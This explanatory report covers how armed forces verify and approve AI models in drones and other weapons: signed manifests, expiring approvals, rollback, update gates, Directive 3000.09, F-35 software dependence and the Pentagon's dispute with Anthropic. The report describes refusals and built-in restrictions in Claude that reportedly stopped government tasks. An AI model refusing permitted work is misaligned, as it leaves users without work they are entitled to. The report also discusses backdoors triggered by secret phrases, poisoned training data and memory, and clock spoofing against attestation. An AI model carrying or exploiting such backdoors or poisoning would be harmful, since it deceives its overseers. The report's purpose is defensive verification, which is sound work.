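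Another option is a message authentication code, a short value that the drone computes from the message and a secret key it shares with the verifier. At 48 bytes each, replies from the whole fleet would take about a minute. But anyone who stole the verifier's copy of the secret keys could fake a reply from every drone. With signatures, the verifier needs only public keys, which can't be used to fake replies.

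The authority can therefore withdraw a model by radio in under a minute but can't realistically replace it that way. A revocation notice should also specify which version the drone may use instead, and that version must already be on board.

### Keys that unlock only after a correct start-up

A drone without a connection can still enforce part of the check by using a sealed key, which its security chip releases only after an approved start-up. With chips that follow the current TPM 2.0 standard, designers can seal the key to any values that the authority has signed. Each software update then carries its own signed values, so the drone does not need a depot visit to reseal the key. The signed values for older software remain valid, however, so the seal should also require a minimum version number.

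Sealing also doesn't stop malicious software from loading an unencrypted model instead. To prevent an attack with that model, designers can also seal the key that the targeting computer uses to sign commands to the weapon-release circuit. A drone with altered software might still fly, but the circuit would reject its commands.

### Checks at the bench and the launch rail

A system with no network connection can still complete the ordinary verification exchange over a cable at a maintenance bench or launch rail. A rugged tablet with a stored manifest can act as the verifier, and signature size hardly matters over a cable.

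Crews already inspect their drones before launch. The Associated Press (2026) describes a Ukrainian unit that checks the batteries, cameras, flight controllers and Starlink equipment. A soldier then goes from drone to drone to make sure each terminal is connected. A version check could be part of the same routine.

If the tablet missed the latest release, it will pass the six old drones from the repair depot, so it should show the crew how old its manifest is. It holds no signing keys, so an enemy who captures it can't use it to approve anything.

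The launch site is also a convenient place to install fixes. The German drone maker STARK and IBM Germany have presented a system that can update individual drones just before launch or after long storage, without a memory stick that might carry malware. But according to UNN's second-hand report, *German drones for Ukraine to receive "express updates" directly on the battlefield*, the updates pass through the German armed forces' network, so it is unclear whether Ukraine could fully use the system.

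Ukrainian drones often change after they leave the factory. A workshop called ReDrone refits up to 2,000 a month, replacing video transmitters whose frequencies the enemy has learned to jam. TechRadar also quotes a Ukrainian officer who thinks every unit should have its own drone laboratory, because frequencies, navigation and software need adjusting so often. If the manifest includes the transmitter's firmware, a refitted drone will fail its check. As with mission boundaries, the authority could give workshops a key that works only for approved types of radio change.

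### Approvals that expire

An enemy can block revocation notices, so the authority can make each approval temporary. The drone holds a short signed record containing the hash of its manifest and an expiry time, and it needs a new record to keep operating past that time. If jamming blocks a revocation notice, the drone can run the revoked version only until its current record expires.

Suppose approvals last 72 hours, and the authority revokes a version just after a unit renews its approval and loses contact. The unit can use the revoked version for at most 72 hours. But if a unit is isolated for five days, its drones are grounded for the last two, even if nothing is wrong with them.

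| Length of approval | Longest use of a revoked version | Grounded during five days of isolation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1 day | 4 days |
| 72 hours | 3 days | 2 days |
| 5 days | 5 days | None |
| 30 days | 30 days | None |

These figures assume that the unit renewed just before losing contact. If it had renewed a day earlier, a 72-hour approval would leave it grounded for three of the five days. Units should therefore renew whenever they have a link instead of waiting until an approval is about to expire. The authority can also set different approval lengths for different systems, such as 30 days for a reconnaissance drone and 72 hours for one that selects its own targets.

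Expiry works only if an enemy can't change the drone's clock. Spoofing that moves the clock forward grounds a healthy drone, and spoofing that moves it back keeps a revoked version usable. *RFC 9124* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz), which covers updates for small civilian devices, warns that an old update can pass as new if the device's time source is flawed. It defines a secure local clock mainly as one that never runs backwards, even through power cuts and updates.

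A drone can keep time for this purpose without GPS. An ordinary quartz clock with its own battery drifts by a few seconds a day, which is negligible over 72 hours, and the drone can reject clock corrections that aren't signed. The authority could also limit an approval to ten flights, which requires no clock, but a drone that rarely flies could then keep a revoked version for months.

Moran and colleagues advise giving the last version of a device's firmware no expiry date, since otherwise the device would stop accepting it once the maker ends support. A weapons programme can do this by leaving the expiry date off the manifest and letting only the short-term approval expire. The authority can then keep renewing the approval after the supplier has gone.

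### Blocking older versions, and returning to them

Rollback protection usually relies on a counter that can only go up. Moran and colleagues require every manifest to have a sequence number, and a device must reject any manifest with a lower number than one it already has. Once a drone has installed version 8, nobody can reinstall a genuine copy of version 7 to bring back a flaw that version 8 fixed.

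The counter doesn't help a drone that missed the latest update. Suppose a drone has been in a crate since version 5, version 6 turned out to have a dangerous flaw, and version 7 is current. If someone offers the drone version 6, it will accept the update because 6 is higher than 5. If the attacker is on the network, Moran and colleagues suggest showing the user an expiry date and asking for confirmation. If the user might be the attacker, they suggest an online check, such as a trusted time server. For an isolated drone, a recently updated launch tablet could replace the online check.

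Rollback protection can also get in the way when an update fails. If version 8 crashes in cold weather, the crew will want version 7 back, but the counter treats them like an attacker. Designers have a few ways to resolve this:

- The drone keeps version 7 in spare memory and raises the counter only after version 8 has completed a test flight. Until then, an enemy who can make version 8 fail can also force the drone back to version 7.
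- Each release has an ordinary version number and a separate security number, which the authority raises only when older releases have become dangerous. The drone blocks a return only if it would lower the security number.
- The authority signs the files of version 7 again as version 9. If the drone still has those files, only the new manifest and signatures have to reach it, which takes about a minute even on the slow radio.

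The security number looks best for isolated units because it lets crews return to an earlier version without asking anyone, but only if the authority still considers that version safe. It also uses fewer fuses where the counter is made of them. A chip with 64 fuses for this purpose would run out in just over five years if it burned one for each monthly release, but they would last much longer if it burned one only for serious flaws.

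### Neighbouring drones that vouch for one another

Drones in a group may be able to reach one another even when none can reach the authority. In collective attestation, the devices in such a group check one another and produce a joint report. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020) identifies SEDA, from 2015, as the first such scheme.

*PADS* (2018) explains that SEDA arranges devices in a tree with the verifier at its root. Each device checks its neighbours and reports to the device above it until the results reach the verifier. Every device needs a small program in read-only memory and hardware that restricts access to memory. According to *SEDAT* (2021), SEDA lets a verifier check a million devices in seconds.

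In the example fleet, a tree in which each drone collects results from two others would have nine levels, and the final report might read "394 of 400 passed". *ERASMUS* (2017) notes that such reports range from a yes or no for the whole group to the state of every device. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a review, lists identifying the faulty devices as an unsolved problem. With only 400 drones, the 50-byte list described earlier would be short enough to send, provided each drone's result is preserved as reports move up the tree.

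SEDA suits drones in a hangar better than drones in flight because all devices have to stay connected throughout the check. ERASMUS avoids this requirement by having each device measure itself on a schedule and store the results until somebody collects them. With hourly measurements, a drone isolated for five days would bring back 120 hashes, or about 5.8 kB. As with repeated checks during a flight, the schedule should be hard to predict.

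*A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes another design for drone swarms, in which each drone compares its software with a known good configuration, then shares the result with the group through a consensus procedure. *ESAU* (2026) assigns the checking to a cloud service that nobody has to trust. An isolated unit can't reach a cloud service, but a relay drone might do a similar job.

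Physical capture is harder to detect. A protocol called DARPA, which shares its initials with the Pentagon agency, treats a long absence as a sign of capture. *slimIoT* (2018) explains that the protocol assumes a physical attack keeps a device offline for at least a known minimum time. If that minimum were 30 minutes, jamming an area for that long would cause the protocol to flag every drone there as possibly captured.

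Attackers can also exploit the links between drones. *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) warns that attackers can compromise a few drones and use their connections to influence others. *SEDAT* adds that an attacker can disrupt a large network by targeting one device during a collective check. A later scheme, SANA, limits this disruption with tokens from a trusted third party. Reports from neighbouring drones therefore justify sending a drone to the bench, but they are a poor reason to clear one that has failed its own check.

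### When a system fails its check

A system that fails or can't complete its check may refuse to operate, operate with reduced functions, or operate normally and record the failure. The choice depends partly on how often harmless faults cause failures. Suppose the fleet makes 400 flights a day, 1 percent of checks fail for harmless reasons, and one drone in 10,000 has been altered. Crews would see about four false alarms a day and a genuine case about once every 25 days. With that many false alarms, they would probably look for a way around the check.

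The choice also depends on what the weapon does and whether a person can take over.

| System | Response that seems best | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun against incoming missiles | Operate and record, using an older targeting program if there is one | The crew has seconds, and a gun that won't fire may cost them the ship |
| Reconnaissance drone | Send video without marking vehicles automatically | People can study the pictures themselves |
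| Attack drone with a human operator | Let the operator fly it and choose the target | A person can replace the missing function if the link holds |
| Drone that selects its own targets | Refuse to arm | Nobody would be there to correct a wrong choice |
| Planning model in a command post | Refuse until staff have checked it | Staff can work without it for a while, and its errors could affect many units |

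Nuclear weapons combine both demands, since they must always work when ordered and never otherwise.

Shutting a drone down after a failed check is much safer on the ground than in the air. Before launch, the only loss is one flight, but a drone that shuts down in flight may crash on friendly troops or be captured by the enemy. If a check fails in flight, the drone should no longer be allowed to attack but should still be able to fly home.

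An enemy who can't load a malicious model may instead try to stop the fleet from using any model. If approvals last 72 hours, they could jam renewals for three days and attack on the fourth. They could also set the drones' clocks forward, damage one file on each drone so that its hash no longer matches, or attack the servers that issue approvals.

The closest real cases involve checks and services other than model verification. In an account published by the Kyiv Post, Ukrainian military intelligence said it had breached the software that Russian forces use to modify DJI drones. It said that servers for friend-or-foe identification stopped working and Russian units lost access to their drones. The account includes no independent confirmation. The 2025 attack on the "1001" servers also kept drones from receiving their firmware.

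Refusal can also disrupt friendly forces whose paperwork is late. On 5 February 2026, SpaceX cut off Starlink terminals that were not registered in Ukraine. OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, reports that this contributed to worse communications in Russian units and, according to a Ukrainian defence ministry adviser, caused no serious problems for Ukraine's forces. But the same adviser acknowledged that some Ukrainian troops who had not promptly applied for registration had problems (DroneXL, 2026). Fewer than half of the estimated 200,000 terminals in Ukraine had come through official channels, so many legitimate ones were missing from the government's records.

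An authority can make refusal harder to exploit by staggering the end times of approvals so that they don't all lapse on the same morning. It can also let two officers together unlock one 48-hour extension. The drone records the extension and doesn't allow another until it has been back in contact. The unit isolated for five days could then fly throughout, but it could also use a revoked version for up to five days instead of three.

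Reduced functions help only if they still work under the conditions that caused the failure. If jamming has prevented a renewal, it will probably block remote control as well. Losing the AI functions also does the most harm during jamming, because they exist partly to keep drones useful then. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from about 10 to 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent. With 100 drones, switching it off could reduce the number of successful strikes from about 75 to about 15.

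Checking each function separately would reduce that loss. Ukrainian companies already sell navigation and target recognition as standalone modules, according to CSIS. If each module had its own manifest and approval, a drone with a revoked recognition model could still use its approved navigation module to fly to a place its operator had chosen before launch.

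## Approving systems that change after fielding

The checks described so far compare a drone's files with a list that changes only when the authority signs a new one. Some military AI systems change more often because engineers retrain them to keep up with the enemy, and some designs could adjust themselves in use. How much a manifest can still verify depends on what changes.

| What changes | What the manifest can still establish | What it leaves open |
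|---|---|---|
| Nothing (frozen weights) | The exact version on board | Only whether that version is still good enough |
| A replaceable adapter on frozen weights | The base model and the adapter in use | Whether anyone tested that combination, unless the manifest lists combinations |
| The weights, through periodic retraining at a depot | The exact version, with a new manifest for each release | Whether earlier test results still hold |
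| The weights, through continuous learning on the drone | The starting weights, the learning program and its limits | The weights in use today |
| A growing memory beside frozen weights | The weights, the program that manages the memory, and its starting contents | What the memory holds today |

The number of configurations to test grows quickly when a system can combine adapters. A system that loads one of ten adapters at a time has ten configurations, but if it can also load any two together, it has 45 more.

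Continuous learning makes verification hardest. If each drone adjusts its weights after every flight, the fleet could hold 400 different models by the end of the first day, and none would match the manifest. To confirm a drone's current weights, an inspector would have to replay everything it had learned, using the same kind of exact record needed to retrace training. At 15 GB of pictures per flight, a day of 400 flights would add 6 TB to that record.

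If a drone's model learns in flight, an enemy could also change it without touching the drone, by controlling what the camera sees. A civilian example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from the people who talked to it. Microsoft withdrew it within a day of its launch in March 2016 because users had taught it to post abuse. In a safer design, the drone saves its pictures and keeps using the approved weights during the flight, and depot staff retrain the model afterward.

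A growing memory is easier to miss because the weights still match. Suppose a command post's language model keeps notes from earlier reports, and somebody slips in a false report that the enemy has started painting its trucks like ambulances. The model's later answers may change even though every hash in the manifest is correct. The system can log each addition with its hash and author, which lets a checker confirm that the memory holds only the approved starting contents and the logged additions. Clearing the memory also restores the tested configuration.

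### Why freeze a model, and why change it

The argument for fixed versions is that test results apply only to the version tested. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model misidentifies fewer than one ambulance in 1,000, testers need it to classify about 3,000 pictures of ambulances without a mistake. They have to repeat the test after retraining because the new weights may get some of the same pictures wrong. Networks that learn new examples often get worse at old ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

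But test results also apply only to the conditions of the test, and the enemy can change those, as jamming and new drone types in Ukraine show. Conditions also vary by location. Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, told Latent AI that the seabed in the Red Sea looks different from the one off Hawaii, so a mine-detection model has to adapt to each.

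Callahan wants forces to keep testing models on new data from operations and exercises, but acknowledges that getting this data back to developers without slowing operations is a problem. Retesting doesn't require retraining, so an authority can run the approved version on last month's pictures and, if it now misses half the camouflaged vehicles, decide whether to replace, restrict or withdraw it.

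### The US Navy's mine-hunting models

The best-documented military example of fast retraining is Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations), which supplies models to the US Navy's unmanned underwater vehicles. At an exercise in autumn 2023, the Navy collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider set of threats and returned them to the operators. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the time for a model update fell by 97 percent, from six months to a few days.

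Domino Data Lab, which supplies the project's central software and so is not a neutral source, says that retraining fell from 12 months to six days and deployment to the vehicles from six months to six days. Its *Case Study* gives two weeks for each instead. The difference may reflect different dates or ways of counting. By either account, the project cut a cycle of about a year and a half to four weeks or less.

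A $16.5 million Navy award widened the work beyond mines, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). In 2026 the Navy followed with a contract worth up to $99.7 million for software that can train the vehicles to recognize new types of mine within days, Baird Maritime reported.

These figures measure speed but don't show how the Navy decides whether a retrained model is fit to go back to sea. That decision could easily become the slowest part of the cycle. If retraining and deployment take six days each, a three-month test between them would lengthen the cycle from 12 days to more than 100.

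### Approving the procedure

The authority can save time by approving a procedure for making updates, along with strict limits on what they may change. Any update that follows the procedure and stays within the limits can then go to the fleet without a full new approval. The procedure needs four parts.

**Permitted data.** The authority specifies which cameras and units may supply new pictures, who labels them and who checks the labels. These rules make it harder to slip in pictures like the 200 photographs of striped trucks labelled "ambulance", though a careless checker could still let them through.

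An approval might allow an update to change the weights but not the decision program, the confidence threshold or the list of things the drone can mark. The size of the weight change is a poor measure of the danger, so it is better to limit how much the model's decisions may change on a fixed set of pictures.

Every update has to be tested on the compiled file that the drones will load. The test needs ordinary cases and difficult ones, such as Callahan's example of identical pickup trucks that both civilians and irregular fighters use. The people who train the model shouldn't see the test pictures, because they could then tune the model to those pictures.

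**A hash-linked log.** Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

new entry = hash(previous entry, data, code and settings, test results, new weights)

As with the start-up measurements, changing one log entry changes every later one. To reconstruct version 12, an auditor starts from the version the authority originally approved and repeats the updates in order, comparing the weights with the log after each. The auditor needs the log, the archived pictures, and exactly repeatable training.

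The authority signs a manifest for the procedure, covering the training code, the test pictures and the pass marks. A computer at the depot, called the gate, runs the test and holds a key that can sign only new weights. The drones still reject any update that changes the other files. An enemy who controls the gate can approve a bad model for all 400 drones, so the gate needs at least as much protection as the release keys.

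Civilian medicine already has a system like this. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. If a company's plan covers retraining its scan-reading software on images from new scanners, it can do so later without another application. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the changes, set out how the company will make and test them, and assess their risks. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and the assessment must consider their individual and combined effects.

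The comparison has limits. Tumours don't change their appearance to fool a scanner, but if an enemy learns what the gate tests, it can look for what the gate leaves out. Hospitals also often find out later whether a diagnosis was right, whereas after a strike nobody may ever establish what the vehicle was. A weapons programme therefore gets much weaker warning that an update has gone wrong.

### One update of the example fleet

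Suppose the enemy covers its vehicles with a new kind of netting, and the 400 drones miss almost half of them. Units send back 3,500 pictures. A second team checks the labels and sets 500 pictures aside for testing. The depot retrains the model on the other 3,000, mixed with the original training data to limit forgetting, then compresses and compiles it. The gate runs the finished file on 10,500 pictures.

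| Test | Pictures | Approved version | Update | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary military vehicles found | 8,000 | 7,360 | 7,372 | No fewer than the previous version | Pass |
| Vehicles under the new netting found | 500 | 275 | 430 | At least 400 | Pass |
| Ambulances and other protected vehicles wrongly marked | 2,000 | 10 | 13 | At most 4 more than the previous version | Pass |

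The gate adds an entry to the log, signs a manifest with the new hash, and sends the release to the depots. A unit engineer who has retrained a better model can also use this process to get it into service lawfully and fairly quickly.

The update seems worthwhile on its own, because the drones find 155 more of the 500 netted vehicles and make three more mistakes among 2,000 protected ones. But if the depot makes one update a month and each adds three mistakes, every update would pass. After a year, the model would wrongly mark 46 of the 2,000 protected vehicles, or 2.3 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for the version that the authority approved. The error rate would be more than four times as high, though nobody had decided to accept that.

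The rule failed because it compared each update only with the one before. If it also barred any version from wrongly marking more than 16 of the 2,000, the third update, with 19, would go to the authority for a decision. Comparing with the original also makes it easier to tell a real change from chance, since a rise from 10 to 13 on one set of pictures could easily be luck, but a rise from 10 to 46 could not.

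A bad update can also pass the tests if engineers keep submitting new attempts until one succeeds. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64 percent. The log therefore has to include failed attempts, and the authority should limit the number of attempts and replace some of the test pictures from time to time.

Even a strict limit applies only to what the test covers. If the test contains no school buses, the model's treatment of them could change with every update and the test results would not show it. The authority can reduce this risk by letting the approval of the procedure expire, for example after six updates or six months, and then repeating the full original tests.

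Ukraine's battlefield software Delta shows how much a military system can change through small additions. According to CSIS, volunteers began it in 2016 as a digital map, and it grew one application at a time to include friend-or-foe identification and AI analysis of live video. An official could infer very little about the software that units use today from an approval of the 2016 map.

### Directive 3000.09

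The main US rule on these questions is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 original, calls it the directive's first major update.

The directive treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Many such weapons need a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. Among other requirements, the weapon must have shown adequate performance and reliability "under realistic conditions". Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are exempt from review, so the example drones would be exempt if a person chooses targets from the vehicles the drones mark.

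If a weapon changes after its initial operational testing, the directive requires new verification and testing to make sure that critical safety features still work. This includes a regression test, automated where feasible, which repeats earlier tests to see whether the change has broken anything. A gate like the one above fits this rule well. A previously approved weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved.

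"Substantially" is hard to apply to a neural network. Before the 2023 edition, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had asked the Pentagon to define how the senior review would handle retrained models. The new wording does so only in part. In the example, none of the twelve monthly updates differs substantially from the one before, but the twelfth arguably differs substantially from the original. The natural reading is to compare each version with the one the officials approved, and a programme should write that into its procedure.

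Some officials have misunderstood even the simpler parts of the policy. CSIS describes an army colonel developing counter-drone technology who thought the policy forbade a use of autonomy that was exempt from senior review.

Senior officials can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", according to Human Rights Watch (2023). Those are also the cases in which units most want a quick update. There is little public record of the review. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it.

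The White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered a new edition within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published it, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, US senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid rewrite could put American and allied troops at risk, and asked what would protect them if the rewrite shortened testing. Congress is also working on its own rules, some of which a Senate panel approved in July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

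If the new edition also covered targeting software, as CSIS wants, the rule on changed systems would apply to programs like Delta. These programs may change every week, so the department would need either far more reviews or an accepted way to approve a procedure.

A separate Pentagon instruction on software took effect on 8 September. It requires each part of the department to check an AI system's performance before deployment and monitor it in operation, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. The instruction also requires records of AI models and datasets, but only those used to write or test software, so a drone's own vision model may not be covered.

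### British policy and international law

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its main AI policy, Joint Service Publication 936, in November 2024. It covers all defence AI, not only weapons, and applies throughout a system's life, so a team remains responsible after the initial approval. It also makes designated senior officers responsible for how their parts of the ministry use AI. The policy suits systems that change, but a programme still has to decide how large a change should trigger a new approval.

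Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. The International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review an existing weapon again if a modification alters its function. Teaching a drone to recognise people clearly alters its function, but retraining it to recognise trucks under camouflage netting probably doesn't.

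A lawyer who reviews an update procedure has to consider every version it could produce. This is manageable if the procedure sets a fixed list of targets and a limit on mistakes, but close to impossible if the weapon learns in flight without such limits.

In 2021 the ICRC called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon that retrains itself between launch and attack is an obvious candidate for that ban, because its commander can't know which version will choose the target. The ICRC's concern also covers weapons with frozen weights, because a network can be opaque even if it never changes.

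No treaty yet contains such a ban. The 128 members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, and at their November 2026 conference the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the members instead gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that support or are open to negotiating binding rules. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty. At 12 days per cycle, the fastest pace that Domino reports for Project AMMO, a model could go through about 60 updates during the experts' two-year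 mandate.

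## Checking software that the supplier controls

An armed force can check every file against its manifest and still depend on the supplier, who wrote the files and decides when to release the next version. Two public disputes concern this dependence. European politicians have asked whether the United States could switch off the F-35 fighters it sold to their countries. The Pentagon has argued in court that the AI company Anthropic could interfere with its language model, Claude, during military operations.

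Both disputes mix two questions. Can the supplier change or stop the software after delivery? And was the delivered version sound to begin with?

### What F-35 buyers may see, test and alter

The F-35 is probably the best-known case of air forces flying aircraft whose code they can't read. It is not chiefly an AI weapon, but allies have argued about its software for two decades. Most of the agreements covering that software are unpublished, so outsiders rely on officials, auditors and the press.

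The F-35's software runs its flight controls, sensors and weapons, and has more than 8 million lines of code, according to Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's maker. Britain threatened to leave the programme in 2006 over access to the technology, but stayed after being assured that it could operate its jets independently. In November 2009 Jon Schreiber, who ran the programme's international affairs, told Reuters that the United States would not share the source code with any partner. Partners can test the finished software, and British and Dutch squadrons took part in the operational trials in California. But partners can't fix a fault in the software themselves or add a weapon without the programme's help. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2025 that British F-35s would not have the Spear 3 missile until the early 2030s.

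Mission data files are separate from that software. They describe the radars, aircraft and missiles of a particular region so that the jet's sensors can identify them. A jet with an old file still flies but may not recognise a new air-defence radar. Reprogramming laboratories write and test these files. Australia and Britain share one at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and Norway and Italy share another there. These partners can therefore shape their own mission data, but they do so in the United States with the programme's tools.

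The third piece is the logistics network, which tracks parts, repairs and flying hours. The original version, ALIS (Autonomic Logistics Information System), also sent data on foreign jets back to the United States. Partners objected, and the programme paid for filters that let each country withhold some of its data. GAO reported in 2020 that missing or wrong electronic records sometimes led ALIS to mark an aircraft as unfit to fly when it was ready. The Pentagon announced that year that it would replace ALIS with ODIN (Operational Data Integrated Network), and has been doing so in stages.

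| Part | Most partners can | Most partners can't |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft software | Fly it and test it | Read the source code or change it |
| Mission data files | Help write and test them in the Florida laboratories | Produce them entirely at home |
| ALIS and ODIN | Use the network and filter some outgoing data | Run the whole network themselves |

Israel has better terms. It equips its version, the F-35I, with its own electronic warfare equipment, communications equipment and weapons. It also does heavy maintenance at home and has a dedicated test aircraft, which arrived in 2020. By most accounts Israel doesn't have the source code either. Its programs run alongside the American software, so Israeli engineers can change them without touching the rest.

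### The "kill switch" dispute

The argument intensified in March 2025, after the United States paused military aid and intelligence for Ukraine. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German company that makes radars for the rival Eurofighter, told the newspaper Bild that an F-35 kill switch was more than a rumour. He offered no evidence, and added that withholding mission planning data would be an easier way to ground the jets.

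The F-35 programme office answered that there was no kill switch and that its agreements gave all operators what they needed to fly and maintain the aircraft. Lockheed Martin said it delivered all the systems and data customers needed to sustain their jets, and referred further questions to governments. Switzerland's defence ministry said that nobody could block its F-35s electronically from outside, but acknowledged that advanced Western aircraft rely on American services such as satellite navigation and secure data links.

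Other officials were more worried about supplies than about a switch. Portugal's defence minister, Nuno Melo, said that before choosing the F-35, his country had to consider whether it could count on maintenance and components. Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said the jet was not remote-controlled but did depend on parts that circulate among its users.

In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, said on a radio podcast that one could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone, meaning that its owner could bypass the maker's locks and load other software. He gave no details. If the jet checks software signatures, the Dutch would have to break into their own aircraft much as an enemy breaks into a captured drone, but with the advantages of unlimited time and trained mechanics. They would then have to write, test and certify whatever they loaded.

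Nobody appears to have published evidence of a remote off-switch, which would have to include a way for a signal to reach a critical computer, a command that the computer obeys, or an incident in which a jet stopped working on somebody's order. A switch could still exist, because the aircraft has radio links and partners can't search the source code. The programme office's denial is somewhat credible, because discovery of a switch would ruin its export business, but the denial still comes from the seller.

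The evidence that buyers depend on the supplier is much stronger. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme because it had bought Russian air-defence missiles, and the jets already built for Turkey stayed in America. The United States did not need hidden code to withhold them. If it ended support for a country that already had its jets, that country would lose the use of them more slowly, as parts wore out and mission data became outdated.

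The same would happen to an ally that bought the example fleet of 400 drones. Suppose the seller stops sending updates just before the enemy adopts the new netting described in the last section. All 400 drones would still pass every hash check, but they would find only 55 percent of the netted vehicles, compared with 86 percent if they had the update.

### The Pentagon's claim about Claude

The facts of the second dispute come mostly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, on other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which the court papers call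 the Department of War, demanded permission for all lawful uses. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February 2026, and on 3 March Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk.

The government's technical case was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", that the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The first two concerns are about changes to a model in service, but hidden biases and backdoors would already be present on delivery, so defending against them takes different evidence.

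Hegseth relied on two statutes, so the company challenged one designation in the district court in California and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington.

### The August finding

On 27 August, District Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found it undisputed that Anthropic only provides the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor. After that, the weights don't change, and the company can't "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what users ask it. Anthropic also can't patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one. The cloud companies and the Pentagon then test the replacement before anyone approves it for operations, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests.

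These findings apply to Claude Gov as the Pentagon deploys it. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect and sometimes block a request in real time. In 2025 it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but the monitor can't intervene and Anthropic can't see the scores.

The hosting arrangement therefore matters as much as the model. A supplier that runs a model on its own servers can replace or withdraw it at any time. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, mentions that the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June, and developers in India lost access to them overnight.

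The court based its finding on Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut. Nobody reported measuring the models on the Pentagon's servers. The Pentagon could measure them through remote attestation if its manifest also covered the prompts, settings and connecting software on the contractor's platform.

By the time of the ruling, the government had retreated from the claim about interference during operations. It argued instead that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". Lin called this risk hypothetical and found no stated reason to believe that the company had tried this or planned to. She also noted that the government had not explained in its record why testing before deployment would miss hidden biases.

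That was a fair legal criticism of a thin record. Technically, though, the government's fallback claim is harder to dismiss than its original one. The testers give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with baselines and with human answers. If a planted behaviour appears once in 100,000 ordinary prompts, a test of 10,000 prompts has only about a 10 percent chance of triggering it. If the trigger is a secret phrase, the chance is close to zero. But every supplier of large models poses this problem. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so the argument for singling out Anthropic rested on trust.

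### The September ruling and the dissent

On 25 September the appeals court ruled 2–1 for the government. The majority opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), applied a broader law than the one before Judge Lin. The law in her case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 law that the appeals court applied covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use.

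Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that these restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once. He added that a dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed. The district court had read that episode differently. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the operation, but the government identified no attempt to stop Claude's use there. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had confirmed before the designation that the company had no objection.

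The majority did not need to find that Anthropic could interfere with a running model. At the May hearing, Katsas had told the lawyers to forget about a real-time kill switch and consider that the model was unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority answered the kill switch question by saying that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

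A buyer that needs a new model every few months has to accept whatever the supplier trained into it or go without. This dependence doesn't contradict Lin's finding, because the old version keeps running unchanged while the Pentagon tests the new one and decides whether to take it. The question of soundness comes up again with each release.

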